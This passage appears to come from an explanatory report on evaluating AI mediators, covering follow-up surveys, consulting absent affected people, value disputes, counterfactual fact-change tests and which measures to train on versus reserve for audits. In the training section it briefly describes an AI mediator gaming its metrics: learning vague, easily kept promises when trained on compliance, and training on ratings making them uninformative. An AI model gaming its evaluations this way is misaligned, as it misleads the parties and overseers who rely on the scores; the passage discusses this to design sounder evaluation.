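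The follow-up studies in Maryland had trouble reaching people months later, and services that now get replies from only 4 or 10 percent of participants would probably have more trouble. Payment records are more complete, and a platform that handles the payments would already have them. A developer may have replaced the AI model by the time six-month results arrive, but those results would still show whether ratings given on the day had predicted later outcomes.

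### People who were not there

Before the session, the program should list who else the agreement could affect, such as other customers with the same faulty product. Afterwards it should ask some of them, or a representative, about the consequences.

Confidentiality limits what the interviewer can reveal. In a pollution case, residents can describe the state of the river without knowing the agreement's terms. A consumer organization could review an agreement on behalf of other customers under a promise of secrecy. Young children can't assess a custody plan, but an independent person could ask them how the new arrangement is going.

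The mediator shouldn't choose which absent people to ask, because it could leave out those most likely to object. Absent people may also be swayed by a sympathetic explanation as easily as the parties are, so it is better to ask them about the agreement's specific effects than whether it seems fair.

### Disputes about values

Some disputes have no agreed standard of quality. If separated parents disagree about sending their child to a religious school, a lawyer can check that a proposal is legal but can't establish that it is right. A parent who sees the choice as a duty may refuse to assign it any points.

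A tester who doesn't know the best answer can still change one fact and check whether the mediator's proposal changes. For example, a mediator who listens should propose something different to a parent who objects only to compulsory prayer than to one who objects to the school itself. A later survey can also establish whether the arrangement lasted and whether the parents would choose it again.

Sometimes the parties mainly want to be able to talk to each other. Many of the 21 mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed judged their success by communication more than by agreement. In these cases, ratings measure the outcome almost directly, provided the survey includes questions about the other party and not just the mediator.

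The researchers also warn that an AI agent has to decide whose values come first among the mediators, the parties, the institution and the paying client. Whoever chooses the tests has to make the same choice. A company that pays for fast settlements may not care much about people absent from the mediation. Publishing the scores separately would at least let readers see individual results that a single total would hide.

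### Which measures to train on

Joint gains in simulated disputes are well suited to training an AI mediator, provided the mediator has to ask to find out the parties' priorities. The developer can assign those priorities and score thousands of agreements automatically. Tests that change one fact are also easy to automate, but satisfaction ratings are better left out of training.

Expert reviews, later compliance, the views of absent people and a secret set of fact changes are better used to audit a mediator than to train it. The first three are too slow or expensive to provide much training data, and all four are more trustworthy if the mediator has never practiced on them. A mediator trained on compliance, for example, could learn to write vague promises that are easy to keep.

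The experiment on warmth and terms needs repeating after any major round of training, because training on ratings can make those ratings uninformative, as it did in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues.

An audit can also lose its value if a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 50 versions of a mediator all have a true pass rate of 80 percent, and an auditor tests each on a fresh random sample of 100 cases. The best will score about 89 percent by luck alone. The auditor should therefore limit how many versions a developer can submit, and test the chosen one again on new cases before publishing its score.
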